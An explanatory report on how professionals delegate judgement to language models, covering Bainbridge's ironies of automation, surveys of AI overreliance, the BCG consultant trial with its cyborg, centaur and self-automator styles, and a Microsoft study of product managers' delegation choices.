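# Handing professional judgement to language models: effects on work quality, skill, oversight and jobs

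## What it means to hand professional judgement to a language model

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is an AI system trained on text that produces text, code or analysis in response to instructions. Lawyers, consultants, designers, programmers and other professionals use language models for chores such as formatting and tidying prose. Some now use them for nearly all the thinking a task requires and pass on the result with few changes. This can affect the quality of the work, the worker's own skill, the chance that anyone catches a mistake, who is responsible for it, and who gets hired. The evidence on these effects is mixed, and most of it is recent.

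Suppose a manager at a software company asks an analyst what to charge for a new subscription tier. The job has four parts, although the analyst may never think of them separately.

1. Choosing the question. "What should we charge?" could mean the price that brings in the most revenue this year, or the price that wins customers from a rival. These can have very different answers.
2. Choosing the method. The analyst could ask customers what they would pay, study past price changes, or try two prices in two regions.
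3. Doing the work: collecting the numbers, running the calculation, writing the memo.
4. Judging the result. Say the calculation gives $49 a month. Is that believable, when the sales team lost two large accounts last spring over a smaller increase?

Professional judgement lies mainly in deciding what a task needs, how to do it and whether the result is good enough, when no rule settles these questions. Collecting numbers and writing a memo take most of the hours but involve less of this judgement.

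An analyst uses a model as an aid when she picks the question and the method herself and asks the model to write the spreadsheet formulas. She also uses it as an aid when she asks for five possible methods and chooses one for reasons she could defend to her manager. Delegation means deciding, before any use, to hand a task or a decision to the model. Many delegated tasks, such as converting a table from one format to another, require little judgement. But an analyst who pastes in her manager's email and the sales data, asks for a recommendation and forwards the reply has delegated the judgement too. She can also delegate part of the judgement by keeping the question and the final verdict and leaving the method to the model. Her understanding of that method then limits how good her verdict can be.

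Agents make it easier to hand over judgement without noticing. An agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little instruction along the way. With access to the company's sales records, it can turn a one-line request into finished slides, and the analyst may never notice that there was a choice about which question the slides should answer.

A reader also can't tell from the finished memo how much she thought about it. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* that people who reuse a model's output unedited may still have thought carefully about whether to edit it.

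### Losing a skill, never gaining it, and failing to check

Cognitive offloading means using an outside aid, such as a shopping list or a calculator, to reduce the thinking a task demands, whether or not this causes harm.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. For example, a pricing analyst with fifteen years' experience might lose the ability to tell a sound estimate of demand from a bad one. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because the model did the work that would have taught it. A graduate who joins the pricing team and forwards model-written memos from the first week is at risk of this. Unlike the analyst, the graduate has no earlier skill to refresh, and may not notice the gap for years because there is no earlier performance to compare with.

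Writers often don't distinguish de-skilling from never-skilling. HR Dive (2026), a trade publication on personnel management, describes research by Dirk Lindebaum of the University of Bath and others on "epistemic de-skilling" among managers. They use the term for the loss of knowledge that managers would normally develop through experience, reflection and dealing with people, but failing to develop that knowledge in the first place is never-skilling. Lindebaum's group expects the damage mainly among managers under heavy time pressure who use the model as a shortcut. They also think that managers who use its answers to challenge their own assumptions can sharpen their thinking.

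Technical AI researchers have hardly studied the subject. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from the leading AI conferences in 2025 and found 10 on threats to cognition and mental health, and none on deskilling. The subject still seems neglected even though a keyword search misses papers that use other words and some relevant work appears elsewhere (Lee and colleagues published at a conference on human-computer interaction).

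Oversight means that a person checks a model's work and has the knowledge and power to correct or reject it. An analyst who is free to reject the $49 figure but cannot follow the calculation has the power without the knowledge. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, and it can make oversight fail even when the overseer has both knowledge and power. For example, the analyst remembers the lost accounts and suspects that $49 is too high, but sends it anyway because the model had more data. Lee and colleagues use a related term, overreliance, for accepting recommendations that are wrong. By that definition, someone who approves a correct but mediocre memo without judging it has not over-relied on the model.

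Accountability means having to answer for the work and bear the consequences if it is wrong. The analyst and the company remain accountable no matter how little of the thinking they did.

### The ironies of automation

Engineers faced a version of this problem in chemical plants, power stations and cockpits decades before language models. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

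A designer who thinks human operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. That leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice are watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.

Taking over from a machine requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves an industrial process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and sends it swinging around the target. After a long spell of watching a machine do the job, the experienced operator may be a novice again. Mental skills fade too, because people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. People learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing what happens, so teaching this in a classroom without practice mostly fails.

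The cases the machine cannot handle tend to be unusual, since it deals with the ordinary ones. They require more skill than average, but the operator is less skilled for lack of recent practice and has no feel for the current state of the plant. Operators on manual control might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get that feel.

Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does little to help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, the company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, but then asks the operator to check the computer's decisions, which Bainbridge calls an impossible task.

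Bainbridge also saw that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned to run it by hand, so for a while the plant depends on skills that their successors will not have. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

At the pricing desk, the model handles routine renewals and the analyst handles unusual cases, such as a product with no rivals and no sales history. Analysts used to work through a hundred ordinary cases before reaching one like that.

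Control rooms and offices are only partly alike. Bainbridge's operators often had only minutes or seconds to respond, and the paper ends by remarking that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. An analyst with a free afternoon can redo an estimate. Research on monitoring dials also may not tell us much about reading memos. In other ways, the office is worse off. Bainbridge wanted computers to decide by methods a person could follow if they had to check the details. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but a bad memo from a language model can read as fluently as a good one.

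*Ironies of Automation* argues from other people's studies, some of which show automation helping. Pilots reported that under autopilot they planned less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions but planned more during emergencies with the aircraft itself, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. Bainbridge's remedy was practice, through a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, time on a simulator.

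Language models also produce so much text that checking it becomes a problem. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. By August 2026, interactive AI agents there worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Bainbridge asked who notices when an alarm system stops working, and the same question applies to these tools.

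Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, connects the study to a tradition of research on such problems that developed in the early 1980s. That tradition's central idea is that new automation changes the work people do and creates some new work. Hochstein also fairly objects that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. Half a week of unread text is less worrying than it sounds if much of it was never worth reading.

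### What 319 office workers said about their own thinking

Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research asked whether people think less about a task when they trust the AI more. Through the online research platform Prolific, they recruited 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Of these, 97% used ChatGPT. Each participant described three real tasks, and the researchers kept 936 examples after removing vague and duplicate ones. For each example, participants said whether they had done any critical thinking. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence that they could do the task without AI, that the AI could do it, and that they could evaluate what it produced.

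They reported critical thinking in 555 examples, about 59%. In roughly four cases out of ten, then, people said they had done none.

Confidence in the AI had the strongest link with reported critical thinking. Each extra point on the five-point scale went with about half the odds of reporting it (the coefficient is −0.69 in log odds, and e^−0.69 is about 0.50). For example, if a task had a 60% chance of some reported critical thinking, one more point of confidence in the AI would put that chance at about 43%. The odds were about 30% higher for each extra point of self-confidence and about 36% higher for each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output, but these two links are smaller and statistically less secure. General trust in AI showed no significant link once the researchers had accounted for confidence in the particular task.

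Participants also compared how much effort six kinds of thinking took with and without AI. They reported less effort with AI in 79% of the relevant examples for comprehension and 76% for putting ideas together, but in only 55% for evaluation, the activity closest to judging the result. Their written answers suggest that they spent less of their effort on producing the work and more on steering the AI and checking its output.

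When explaining why they skipped the thinking, 83 participants mentioned trust in the AI or reliance on it. Another 58 described trouble inspecting the output, for instance because they did not know the subject well enough, and 44 mentioned lack of time. A sales representative had little time to consider results because missing a daily quota could mean losing the job. Someone who wrote marketing campaigns with ChatGPT left verification to another part of the team, which is sensible as long as those colleagues check the work rather than assume that the writer did.

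The survey supports only limited conclusions. The data are self-reports, and Lee and colleagues found that participants sometimes confused less effort in general with less critical thinking, often when they were happy with the output. Each person answered at one point in time, so the survey cannot separate cause from effect. Trust in the AI may lead people to stop thinking critically, or easy tasks may produce both the trust and the lack of thought, because they justify confidence in the AI and need little reflection. The sample was young (72% were under 35) and contained only regular users of AI. The standard for "critical thinking" was also undemanding, since the researchers' introductory examples included checking the tone of an email.

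The survey is decent evidence that people report less scrutiny where they trust the AI more. Most importantly, though, it didn't measure skill at any point, so it can't show whether anyone lost an ability.

### How common is near-total delegation?

No source measures the share of professionals who delegate most of their judgement to a language model. The figures that exist measure neighbouring things.

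The largest set comes from Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. It sorts conversations into augmentation, where the person and model work together, and automation, where the person asks for a complete task and adds little or nothing. In Anthropic's September 2025 report, automation accounted for 77% of business use through the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. On Claude.ai, the chat product, it was about 50%, and the balance there has hardly changed in later reports. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found a slight rise in augmentation. PPC Land, a trade news site, puts augmentation at 52% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026.

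"Automated" is a poor measure of "delegated judgement", though. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) counts both a request to translate a document and an email that the user keeps sending back for changes of tone as automated. The user delegates little judgement in either case. A long conversation can count as augmentation even if the model supplied every idea.

The June report also contains a more informative measure, a rating from 1 to 5 of how much each user left for Claude to decide. Ratings were low for translations and calculations and high for websites and presentations. They averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, than in its chat and Cowork products. About two thirds of that gap arose because people left more to Claude on the same tasks. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article went through 13 rounds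 of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. A gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions on the same model, so the design of the product seems to affect how much people delegate.

However, people were more involved in tasks from better-paid occupations. In the same data, conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had about one and a half times as many human turns as those from the worst-paid third.

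Anthropic also linked usage records to survey answers from about 9,700 people. Those who delegated more expected AI to help their pay and job prospects more, and they were about as likely as others to say they were learning more. Anthropic concedes that these self-assessments do not rule out a loss of skill. The respondents are regular Claude users who chose to answer, so their optimism is not surprising.

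*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) gives a more direct estimate for one workplace, based on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's own engineers and researchers. They used Claude in 59% of their work on average, yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of it. They handed over tasks that were easy to check, low in stakes or boring, and mostly kept high-level design and matters of taste. In its *Claude at Work Survey*, Anthropic asked what share of their work people *could* fully delegate, so the question was as much about the model's ability as about their habits. Respondents also knew that their answers were not anonymous and that their employer sells the product.

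The boundary was already shifting between February and August 2025, when design and planning grew from 1% to 10% of Claude Code use in the company's logs and the average number of human turns per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Agents now work six hours for every employee hour, so the 20% ceiling is probably out of date.

Some of these engineers recognised Bainbridge's problem in themselves. Supervising Claude requires the coding skills that heavy use of Claude may weaken, which Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". A few solve problems without Claude to maintain their skills. Others were not worried, and one thought that lost skills could come back if anyone needed them.

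For *The Pulse of Work in 2026* (2026), GoTo and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 1,250 knowledge workers and 1,250 IT decision-makers in ten countries between November 2025 and January 2026. GoTo is a vendor of communications and IT-support software with AI features. Half of the employees said they rely too much on AI at work, 30% felt they could not function without it, and 28% trusted it more than their own judgement. 55% did not consistently review its output even for high-stakes work, and 43% had used output that they suspected was poor or wrong. The share who admitted using AI for high-stakes strategic decisions rose from 20% to 29% in a year.

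GoTo's survey warrants some caution because GoTo does not state how it recruited its respondents, and "not consistently" covers a person who skips one check in twenty. GoTo also reports that 80% of employees fail to use AI to its full potential. It therefore describes staff as using AI both too much and too little, and recommends better tools as part of the answer to both. The 43% figure still deserves some weight, because people have little reason to invent such an admission.

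Surveys of workers who receive poor AI-made work from colleagues cover only the handovers that went wrong. The closest we have to a direct count is an experiment in which 27% of consultants delegated a whole task to the model, but that is a share of people working on one assigned problem.

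## Consultants who let the model do a whole task

The experiment in which 27% of consultants delegated a whole task took place in May and June 2023 at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm. BCG ran it with researchers from four business schools. The 758 participants were about 7% of the firm's consultants who do not manage others, and about half of them had been at BCG for a year or less. They used GPT-4, then the most capable model available. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*.

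### The 2023 trial

Of the 758 consultants, 385 planned the launch of a new shoe and 373 advised a fictitious company on its brands. All of them first did a similar task without AI, which gave the researchers a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group continued without AI, another used GPT-4 in a chat tool that recorded every prompt and reply, and the third had the same tool plus videos and documents on writing good prompts. Because assignment was random, the model is the likely cause of any large difference between the groups.

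Participants had reasons to try hard. Those who made an honest effort earned a credit towards their annual BCG bonus, although the bottom 5% lost it, and supervisors were told who was in the top 20%. Participants earned nothing extra for working quickly. A senior manager confirmed that BCG does not consider how many hours a piece of work took when it appraises staff, provided the work arrives on time.

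Consultants had 90 minutes to answer 18 questions for the shoe project. Among other things, they had to think of at least ten shoes for a neglected market, divide footwear buyers into segments, draft a press release and write a memo to motivate staff. The researchers had already checked that GPT-4 could give useful answers to simple prompts on this material. Three business students marked each answer from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI.

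Consultants without AI averaged 4.38, those with GPT-4 averaged 5.68, and those who also had the prompting lessons averaged 5.86. The typical gain with AI was about 32%. Consultants with AI also completed 12% more of the questions and reached the last one about 25% sooner.

The 32% is lower than the figure that made the study famous. The working-paper version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) put the gain at more than 40%, with two markers per answer instead of three. The size of the gain depends on who does the marking. It was 17% to 19% when GPT-4 marked the answers, and 36% to 39% when design students with footwear experience did. All of these markers gave higher marks to the work done with AI.

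Weaker consultants seemed to gain most. In the working paper, those in the bottom half on the baseline task later scored 43% above their own baseline, and those in the top half scored 17% above theirs. Some of that gap is probably regression to the mean. A good consultant who happened to do badly on the baseline task would be placed in the bottom half and would score higher next time even without GPT-4, so the increase would make the model look more helpful than it was.

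Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that the prompting lessons led people to paste more of GPT-4's text into their answers, and that people who pasted more got better marks. The ideas of those who used AI were also more alike. Leaving much of the writing to GPT-4 was still a sensible choice for an individual consultant who wanted a good score on the shoe project.

### A case built to defeat GPT-4

The other 373 consultants worked on a case about Kleding, a fictitious clothing company. In BCG's description of the case, Kleding's chief executive wants to understand how its three brands, Kleding Man, Kleding Woman and Kleding Kids, are performing. Each consultant had a spreadsheet of financial results, notes from interviews with company insiders, and up to an hour to write a memo of 500 to 750 words. The memo had to name the brand that most deserved investment and suggest ways to improve it.

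The researchers wanted a case that consultants would handle well but GPT-4 would get wrong if someone just pasted in the instructions and documents. They started from the kind of business case BCG uses in job interviews and revised it several times. In the final version, the spreadsheet looks complete, but subtle details in the accompanying interviews change what the numbers mean. GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion even when it had both the spreadsheet and the interviews.

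BCG consultants who had not taken part marked each recommendation right or wrong. Without AI, 84.5% of participants chose the right brand. With GPT-4, 70.6% did, and with GPT-4 and the prompting lessons, 60% did. Together, the two AI groups were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than the group without AI. They also spent less time on the case, averaging 31 minutes with GPT-4 and 26 with GPT-4 and the lessons, compared with 38 without AI.

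Their memos read better, though. Markers who did not know the right answer scored each memo from 1 to 10 for clarity, coherence and persuasiveness. The average was 5.9 without AI, 6.9 with GPT-4, and 7.3 with GPT-4 and the lessons. Even wrong memos written with AI scored about 7, compared with about 6 for correct memos written without it. A partner who read one of each without opening the spreadsheet would probably have preferred the wrong one.

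Launching a shoe and choosing a brand look about equally hard to a consultant, but GPT-4 helped with the shoe launch and misled people on the brand choice. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the uneven boundary between the tasks AI does well and the tasks it does badly a "jagged technological frontier". Workers have trouble telling which side a task is on, because its difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for a model. A single piece of work can have parts on both sides. In the Kleding case, GPT-4 improved the memo's writing but made its recommendation worse.

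The 19-point loss measures how people behave when the model is wrong, not how often AI misleads consultants in their ordinary work. The researchers looked for a case that GPT-4 would fail, and they tested only one. The loss amounts to nearly a quarter of those who would otherwise have been right, even though nobody had to use GPT-4's answer and all the participants had just done a similar Kleding case by hand, about which sales channel to focus on.

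The study was not fully independent, since BCG collected the data and employed three of the authors. But the researchers registered their outcome measures in advance, and a firm with an interest in promoting AI would have had little reason to invent the Kleding result.

### Three ways of working with the model

Steven Randazzo of Warwick Business School and six of the original study's authors later studied how 244 consultants had used GPT-4 on the Kleding case. These consultants were almost certainly the two groups with AI, which had 125 and 119 members. The team analysed nearly 5,000 interactions with the model and interviewed participants afterwards.

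Four members of the team explain the results in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026). They classify consultants by who decided what needed doing and who decided how to do it. The chief executive had already set the main question, so "what" means the steps towards an answer, such as comparing the brands' growth or looking for the cause of weak sales.

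| | Cyborgs | Centaurs | Self-automators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 244 | 60% | 14% | 27% |
| Who decided what to do | The consultant | The consultant | The model |
| Who decided how | Largely the model | The consultant | The model |
| Chose the right brand | Less often than centaurs | Most often | Less often than centaurs |
| Persuasiveness of the memo | Level with centaurs | Level with cyborgs | Lowest |
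| Reported learning | How to work with AI | The business subject | Neither |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Cyborgs talked with GPT-4 throughout the case. They split the problem into pieces, gave the model a role to play, added data and asked it to rerun the analysis, and objected when they disagreed with its answer. Centaurs asked for specific help. One asked how to calculate an industry's growth rate from 2013 to 2017, got the formula and applied it in Excel. Others wrote their own text and asked GPT-4 to polish it. In the terms used earlier, centaurs used the model as an aid, while self-automators delegated.

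No one let the model choose the steps and then decided for themselves how to do them. Candelon and colleagues conclude that professionals who give up control of what to work on tend to give up control of how to do it as well. This is plausible, but an hour-long case gave people little opportunity to separate the two. In a longer project, a junior employee might well take a task list from a model and do each task without its help.

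The categories also simplify the behaviour they describe. On EdTech (2026), a newsletter on education technology, treats them as useful archetypes drawn from a narrow sample rather than as rigid types, which seems right. The 2023 working paper had only centaurs and cyborgs, because the researchers were then studying people who had used AI and still got the Kleding case right. They added the third group when they looked at everyone.

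### A self-automator's hour

*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes what self-automators typically did. In the Kleding case, a session following that pattern would go roughly like this.

A consultant has just finished the sales-channel case without AI, so she knows how to use numbers and interviews together in this kind of problem. She copies the new request, the spreadsheet and the interview notes into a single prompt and asks GPT-4 for the memo. It returns a fluent memo of several hundred words that names a brand, explains the choice and suggests how to improve the brand. She may send one more message, perhaps asking for a shorter version. Then she submits the memo with light edits or none.

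She never compares the interviews with the spreadsheet, the step GPT-4 was likely to get wrong. Reading the memo closely would not have helped much, because its argument is coherent. To find the mistake, she would have had to go back to the documents and do part of the case herself.

According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 44% of self-automators changed nothing in the model's output, and the rest made only superficial edits. So about 29 of the 244 consultants, or roughly one in eight, handed in GPT-4's memo word for word.

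These consultants saved time, and the institute accepts that full delegation can be efficient for routine work or tight deadlines. Their memos were the least persuasive of the three groups', but all three groups used AI. As a whole, consultants with AI wrote more persuasive memos than those without it, and the self-automators' memos may have been better than what they would have written alone.

### Did delegation cause the worse results?

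Delegating the whole task may have made the consultants' work worse, but the comparison between the three groups can't establish this, because the experiment randomly assigned access to GPT-4 and not how people used it. Consultants who are weak at business cases, or who have lost interest in a made-up company after several hours, may delegate more and also do worse, without the delegation causing the poor result.

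Consultants who had been at BCG for a year or less were about 12 percentage points less likely to choose the right brand, after allowing for whether they had AI. The researchers scored every participant on the sales-channel task before anyone used GPT-4, so they could have checked whether weaker consultants delegated more. Candelon and colleagues do not mention such a check, and neither does Walsh in *3 ways to use AI*, an account of the research for the MIT Sloan School of Management.

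The groups were also small, with only about 34 centaurs. If 80% of them had chosen the right brand, the margin of error would be about 13 points in either direction. Walsh reports that centaurs were the most accurate, as do Candelon and colleagues, but neither source gives percentages, so the size of the lead is unknown.

The trial's figures limit how much of the damage total delegation can explain. About 65% of the 244 consultants chose the right brand. If everyone except the self-automators had done as well as the people without AI, at 84.5%, the self-automators would have to have been right only about 13% of the time to bring the average down to 65%, which is worse than picking one of the three brands at random.

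That is possible, since the researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. But Candelon and colleagues say that some cyborgs also got it wrong, after they asked GPT-4 to check its work and accepted its confident justification of a wrong answer. So part of the 19-point loss probably comes from people who stayed involved throughout.

The prompting lessons provide better evidence of cause and effect because they were assigned at random. On the shoe project, people with the lessons pasted more and scored slightly higher. On the Kleding case, they finished about five minutes sooner but were right less often (60% against 70.6%). Encouraging people to use the model more seems to have helped on the task it did well and hurt on the one it did badly.

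Even if the lessons had no effect on accuracy, a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in twelve. The lessons may also have changed something other than how much people delegated, such as how much they trusted the tool. They also complicate the claim by Candelon and colleagues that participants sorted themselves into three styles without being given different instructions on how to work with AI. If the 244 participants are the two AI groups, about half of them had training materials on how to work with AI.

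### What the consultants learned

The claims about learning have the weakest support. Candelon and colleagues report that centaurs deepened their knowledge of business, that cyborgs kept theirs and became better at using AI, and that self-automators gained neither kind of skill, which the team calls "no skilling". According to Walsh, the researchers had records of the consultants' interactions with GPT-4 and used follow-up interviews to help explain them. Centaurs, for example, were partly trying not to become too reliant on AI, Walsh reports. Neither account describes a test of skill before and after the case.

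We can't tell from a log whether a centaur who asked for a growth-rate formula still knows it a month later. People who take pride in doing their own analysis may also be more likely to tell an interviewer that they learned from it.

An hour on one case is too short to build or lose much skill. A consultant who pasted in the documents and submitted the reply probably learned little about brand strategy, but one who wrote the memo unaided may not have learned much either. When BCG (2024) did test consultants' knowledge in a later experiment, those who had just done a coding task with AI scored no better on a coding question than those who had not, though no one had warned them about the test.

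Candelon and colleagues warn that firms may be weakening their own expertise. Their evidence is consistent with that worry if self-automators keep working this way for years. For a new consultant, the risk would be never-skilling. The study did not follow anyone over time, so it could not have detected deskilling.

### Is 27% too low?

Hila Lifshitz of Warwick Business School, one of the researchers, thinks the share of self-automators among knowledge workers may be higher than the study found. She told Walsh that the participants were diligent and motivated, concentrated on one task, and knew that researchers were watching. She says that in many organisations people routinely copy information into a model, alter the result slightly and paste it into their work.

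The incentives support her view. BCG's consultants gained nothing by finishing early, and their bonuses depended partly on effort. An employee with nine other memos to write that week has a much stronger reason to hand one to a model.

The 27% figure may also be too high. No real client stood to lose money from a wrong answer about Kleding, and a consultant who had to defend a recommendation to a client might read the interviews more carefully. Dell'Acqua and colleagues say that AI use was strongly encouraged in their setting, and 97.6% of those who had GPT-4 used it at least once. The participants had also volunteered for a study of AI, and most were junior.

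The 27% is therefore best treated as a finding about one case in one firm in the spring of 2023. It does show that many capable people will delegate a whole task, including the judgement, even when their employer is assessing the result.

### GPT-4 and its successors

The trial used a version of GPT-4 that is now more than three years old, so its accuracy on the Kleding case is a poor guide to what models can do now. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that a new model can bring any given task inside the frontier. Current models are far more capable and could probably notice easily that a set of interviews changes the meaning of a spreadsheet.

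If so, the accuracy ranking could reverse. Consultants without AI got the Kleding case right 84.5% of the time. If a model got such cases right 95% of the time, the self-automators would probably be more accurate than the centaurs, and a consultant who overruled the model would usually make the answer worse. The centaurs' lead in 2023 came on a case that the researchers had designed to make GPT-4 fail, so it is weak evidence that keeping control generally makes people more accurate.

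Lifshitz advises consultants to decide what to automate by what is at stake. She would warn them against automating a recommendation like the Kleding one, because such advice is central to their job and mistakes are expensive, but she sees little harm in automating repetitive, low-risk chores. High stakes are a good reason to find out how reliable the model is, but not to prefer a person who is wrong more often, unless doing the work also gives that person knowledge the firm will need later.

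Finding out is difficult because better models may not improve equally at everything. Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's explanation that developers now train models heavily on problems whose answers can be verified, so the models improve sharply in and around those areas but remain uneven elsewhere. Much professional judgement falls outside those areas, since no rule settles what a good answer is. If a newer model fails on one case in twenty of a certain kind, where an older model failed on most, a consultant who delegates all twenty has little chance of guessing which one to redo. The operators Bainbridge described had the same trouble with machines that rarely went wrong.

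More recent work also suggests that a model's skill at doing a task is a poor guide to its skill at helping someone else do it. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compared models that did seven work tasks alone with models that advised a worker. The model that did best alone gave worse advice than other models on five of the seven tasks. On three tasks the worker did better without advice than with any model's advice, and only one model's advice was better than none on average.

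These results apply to consultants only to the extent that the benchmark's worker resembles one. Still, a firm that wants its staff to work like centaurs may need a different model from the one that writes the best memo on its own.

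## Product managers deciding what to delegate

The BCG consultants had about an hour to solve one assigned problem, whereas product managers decide what to delegate to a model many times a week, across very different kinds of task.

A product manager decides what a team should build, for whom and in what order. She talks to customers, studies how they use the product, argues about priorities with sales staff and executives, and writes a specification, which describes what the product must do for the designers and engineers who will build it. She usually writes little of the code. In *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025) describe the role as connecting business goals, users' needs and technical work from the first idea through release and afterwards.

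Product managers can settle few of these decisions by following rules. Suppose customers of an accounting product have asked for twenty features and the team can build four this quarter. The largest customer badly wants one that nobody else wants. Usage data shows what customers do now, but not what they would do with a feature that doesn't exist yet. *How to Get Through the Product Management Bottleneck* recommends that product managers combine interviews, surveys and tests into a gut sense of what users like, so that their decisions can keep pace with AI-assisted coding. It can be hard to tell even afterwards whether a decision was right. In Product Focus' *2026 Survey of the Product Management Profession*, 34% of respondents had no clear main measure of success.

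Deciding how a product should behave matters more when a language model can easily write the code. In a comment on *The Extraordinary as Mundane*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one programmer said they had left several features of a recipe app unbuilt because they had not worked out how the features should behave, even though Claude could easily write the code.

### The Microsoft survey

Ulloa and colleagues studied product managers at Microsoft between April and June 2025. They emailed a survey to 5,111 in one division, and 885 (17%) answered. Of these, 731 also let the researchers see records of how often they used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The researchers also interviewed 15 product managers for about half an hour each.

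The usage figures cover respondents who did not manage other people, who were the majority. Of these, 62% used generative AI daily or almost daily. They used it mainly to draft or refine documents (73%) and to summarise them (52%). Fewer used it for user research or data analysis (22%) or for prototypes and code (12%). Most agreed that it often saved them time (81%) and improved the quality of their work (72%). But 56% did not find that their work took less effort, and 47% said that worries about quality or accuracy limited their use.

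The records only loosely support people's reports of how often they used Copilot. People who reported more use tended to send more queries, but the rank correlation was only 0.37 (1 means the two rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated). A request to fix grammar and a request for a product strategy also each count as one query. The 72% figure reflects people's opinions of their own work, since the researchers didn't have anyone assess the documents.

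"Drafting or refining" covers both a manager who polishes her own specification and one who asks the model to come up with one. To tell them apart, we need to know how people decide what to delegate.

### How they choose what to delegate

From the interviews and written answers, Ulloa and colleagues drew up what they call a Selective Delegation Framework. It has three considerations:

- Identity: whether the task is central to the manager's idea of her profession.
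- Accountability: who has to answer for the result, and what happens if it is wrong.
- Personal and social dynamics: how she will feel about having delegated the task, and how others will see it.

The product manager for the accounting software has to write a monthly newsletter and a specification for a new feature that lets customers schedule payments.

A product manager who delegates a newsletter to a language model probably thinks of it as a chore. She can spot a wrong date in five minutes, and nobody will think less of her for having had help. One Microsoft product manager delegated theirs, but noted that it still went out under their own name and that its mistakes would reflect on them. Someone else could reasonably decide not to delegate the writing. A former journalist in the survey, for example, refused to let AI dilute theirs.

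The specification is closer to what she thinks her job is. She must decide what happens when a scheduled payment fails because the account is empty. If she leaves that out, engineers may spend weeks building the wrong thing, and she will have to explain why. Checking a model-written specification for missing cases would mean thinking through most of the feature herself. She might also find the work less satisfying, as one participant did even when AI only drafted a document. So she makes the decisions herself and perhaps asks the model to turn her notes into prose.

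A product manager's team and company also affect what she delegates. One participant's organisation within Microsoft still expected people to take their own meeting notes, although Copilot could produce them. Participants also considered the company's privacy and security rules.

In practice, product managers delegate some of the work of writing specifications to AI. One respondent praised AI for turning brainstorming notes into requirements, including drafts of the problem statement and possible solutions. Defining the problem takes a lot of judgement, so this manager may have delegated more than the word "draft" suggests.

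The framework also includes no direct question about how well the model does the task. Accountability comes closest, because some participants would not trust an answer they couldn't check quickly. But a manager could follow all three considerations and still delegate a dull task that the model does badly, or keep one that it does better than she does. For example, Microsoft's product managers readily delegated meeting summaries, but people in the Product Focus survey complained that AI summaries credited actions to the wrong person. Identity may be a better guide to preserving skill than to getting good work, because people who keep the tasks they consider central will go on practising them.

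The framework describes the reasons managers gave for their choices, because nobody observed them choosing. *The human side of generative artificial intelligence in business* (2026) offers some support from outside Microsoft. It draws on interviews, focus groups and diaries of strategy consultants, who also chose deliberately which tasks to give to AI. They were concerned about trust, skills, the value they added and what to disclose to clients. This evidence is also self-reported.

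### Unrevised output and pressure to use AI

Some of the delegation described in the same Microsoft study was much less careful. One respondent had to put a lot of work into improving what was sent by colleagues who had "very clearly used GenAI without revising". Another feared a future in which AI systems talk to each other and product managers no longer develop product judgement.

People tended to describe themselves as selective and their colleagues as careless. Both descriptions could be accurate if most people are careful and a few are not. But someone who forwards unedited output has a reason not to mention it in a survey, so the self-descriptions probably make delegation look more careful than it is. Ulloa and colleagues identified the range of themes in the comments but did not count how many people had seen careless work.

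A quarter of the managers also cited pressure from leadership to increase AI adoption. One respondent complained of having to use AI without any discussion of its effects on creativity and "PM strengths". Another said colleagues were flooding chat channels with trivial AI experiments because they feared for their jobs. For these people, being seen to use AI matters more than whether a task suits it.

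Microsoft sells these tools, and all seven researchers list it among their affiliations. Its staff are proud of being "customer zero" for its AI products, and those most interested in AI may have been the most likely to answer. These are reasons to discount the figures on use, time saved and quality. The complaints deserve more weight, since employees had little to gain by making them to company researchers, who published them anyway. Ulloa and colleagues acknowledge that the results might differ at a company that discouraged AI.

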